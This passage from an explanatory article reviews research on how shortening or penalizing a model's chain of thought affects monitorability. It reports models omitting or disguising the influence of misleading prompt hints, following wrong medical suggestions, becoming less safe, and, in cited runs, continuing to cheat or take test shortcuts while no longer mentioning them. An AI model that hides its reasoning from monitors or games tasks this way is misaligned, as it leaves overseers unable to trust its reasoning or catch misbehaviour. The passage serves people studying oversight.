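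Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it with g-mean², scoring how well a monitor could tell from the chain of thought alone whether something added to the prompt had influenced the answer.

One set of prompts tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user might ask whether tax credits for clean energy are sound policy, while a profile or browsing history in the prompt reveals the user's politics. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its base model, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest texts still began by summarizing the user's views and then related the answer to them. The models may have mentioned these views so readily because they are arguably relevant to advice for that user.

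The other prompts were medical exam questions with a sentence suggesting a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues think it is correct. Most settings lost 0.1 or less here too. But with the 512-token target, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's usual reasoning than on how many tokens were left. This helps explain why, in the earlier comparison, Olmo3-7B with the smallest target was much harder to monitor than Qwen3-8B with a fixed budget, even though it wrote more. On a test of general knowledge, training cut Olmo3-7B's average reasoning by 75%, from 3,162 tokens to 783, and Qwen3-8B's by 63%, from 1,595 to 588.

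Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the suggestion's influence was hidden in two ways. Sometimes the reasoning stopped mentioning the suggestion. Among Qwen3-8B's answers that matched the suggestion, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring it in 6% of cases before training and 40% with the smallest target. In one question, a 15-year-old taking two psychiatric drugs develops rigid muscles and a fever after surgery. The right treatment is dantrolene, but the prompt adds that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Both the original and the trained model chose cyproheptadine. The original model's reasoning cited the added sentence as the basis for its choice, while the trained model's reasoning gave a clinical argument for the drug instead. Many readers would probably find the clinical argument more convincing, even though it leaves out what changed the answer.

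In other cases, the text mentioned the suggestion but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached by itself. Such cases rose from 11% to 37% for Qwen3-4B with the smallest target. One chain of thought included the line "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The monitor is instructed not to count a suggestion that the model uses only to check an answer it has already reached, so the lower score partly reflects that rule. A person reading the same line might still suspect that the colleagues' opinion had influenced the answer, but would have no such clue if the text omitted the suggestion.

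Some of the trained models also followed wrong medical suggestions more often. The claim about colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's chance of choosing the suggested option by 21 percentage points before training and by 31 points after training with the smallest target. After that training, the model also disclosed this influence less often. Sycophancy hardly changed or fell slightly.

All three models are small, and the tests involve single questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also wanted to test longer tasks in which a model secretly pursues a second goal, but in preliminary trials even models with 32 billion parameters could not do them reliably. So we can't tell from their results whether a brief chain of thought would reveal sabotage by a capable model working alone for hours.

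### Other experiments with shorter reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that earlier experiments had given mixed results. In *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. But their models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, which a reader who knows only English cannot follow. This presumably worked because Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a simple word counter would count very few.

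Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed it on toy tasks. They penalized only reasoning above a fixed length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' fixed budget works in much the same way, yet it harmed NSG the least of the three rules they tested, so the form of the penalty probably does not explain the harm. How much reasoning the limit allows may matter more. The fall in monitorability on the medical questions was also largest when the target was smallest.

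Shortening a model's reasoning can also change its behaviour, whether or not the reasoning describes that behaviour accurately. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this on Qwen3-8B. They measured how often the model responded safely to harmful requests, how often it completed harmful tasks as an agent, how accurately it answered exam questions in 29 languages, and how often it recognized that a passage did not contain the answer to a question.

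| Version of Qwen3-8B | Tokens per harmful request | Safe responses | Harmful tasks completed | Exam accuracy | Unanswerable questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 682 | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Stated-target training | 553 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| Told to "Be concise" | 880 | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| TokenSkip, which removes tokens | 500 | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% |
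| Trained to prefer short, good answers | 648 | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% |

The stated-target version became less safe on both measures but did better on the exam questions and the unanswerable ones. TokenSkip produced shorter text for harmful requests and its safety declined much less, but it lost the most accuracy on the exam questions. The model told to be concise wrote more in response to harmful requests.

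Zeng and colleagues suggest that training may overwrite what a model has learned about refusing harmful requests, or that shorter reasoning may give it less opportunity to reconsider. Neither possibility explains why the instruction to be concise reduced the share of safe responses, since the instruction didn't change the model's weights and made those responses longer. But the drop was less than six percentage points on 400 requests, so some of it may be due to chance.

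The damage also depended on the model. In a smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, stated-target training barely changed the safety of responses but lowered the rate of recognizing unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%. Safety and brevity improved together in another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, when it was trained on pairs in which the better answer was also the shorter one. The share of safe responses rose from 71.5% to 82.2%, and responses shrank from 1,378 tokens to 376.

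These experiments did not test whether the reasoning was faithful. But like the inconsistent diabetes predictions, they show that making a model more concise may change its decisions. If so, its explanations describe the altered model rather than the original, as with networks retrained to have small circuits.

### Penalizing what the reasoning says

A length rule penalizes every token equally, whereas a penalty on content encourages the model to remove particular statements. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025), which penalized models for reasoning openly about cheating. The models learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

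Google did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run that penalized the model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. The run did not contribute to any released model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

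During the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. A monitor that only counted those words would have shown a large improvement. Features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts also became 26% more common. If shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number taken without mention rose from about 11 to 46.

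In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The reasoning in that run may have stayed the same length, so a reader who treated brevity as a warning sign could have missed the problem.

Rewarding a model for the content of its reasoning can also help, depending on which statements the reward favours. In the experiment with the cheating coding model, rewarding informative reasoning made the cheating much easier to detect, while rewarding extra length did little.

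The training tasks also differed, which confounds the comparison between penalizing content and rewarding brevity. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained their models on maths problems without misleading suggestions, so hiding one never improved the models' scores. In Google's run, the model could take shortcuts during training and avoid the penalty by not mentioning them. Rewarding brevity on tasks where cheating is possible might also remove admissions of cheating, even without penalizing them directly, because they would use up tokens without improving the score.

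### Models that need less text

A model can also write less because it can do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect signs that a model will be hard to monitor: how well it reasons without writing, and how well it can control the content of its written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training reasoned better without writing, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls these signs imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

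If a length rule has removed useful steps, a developer can relax the rule and train the model again. Brevity is harder to reverse when the model no longer needs to write those steps down, because asking for more text may only produce a longer justification. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers have already said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model can evade a monitor.
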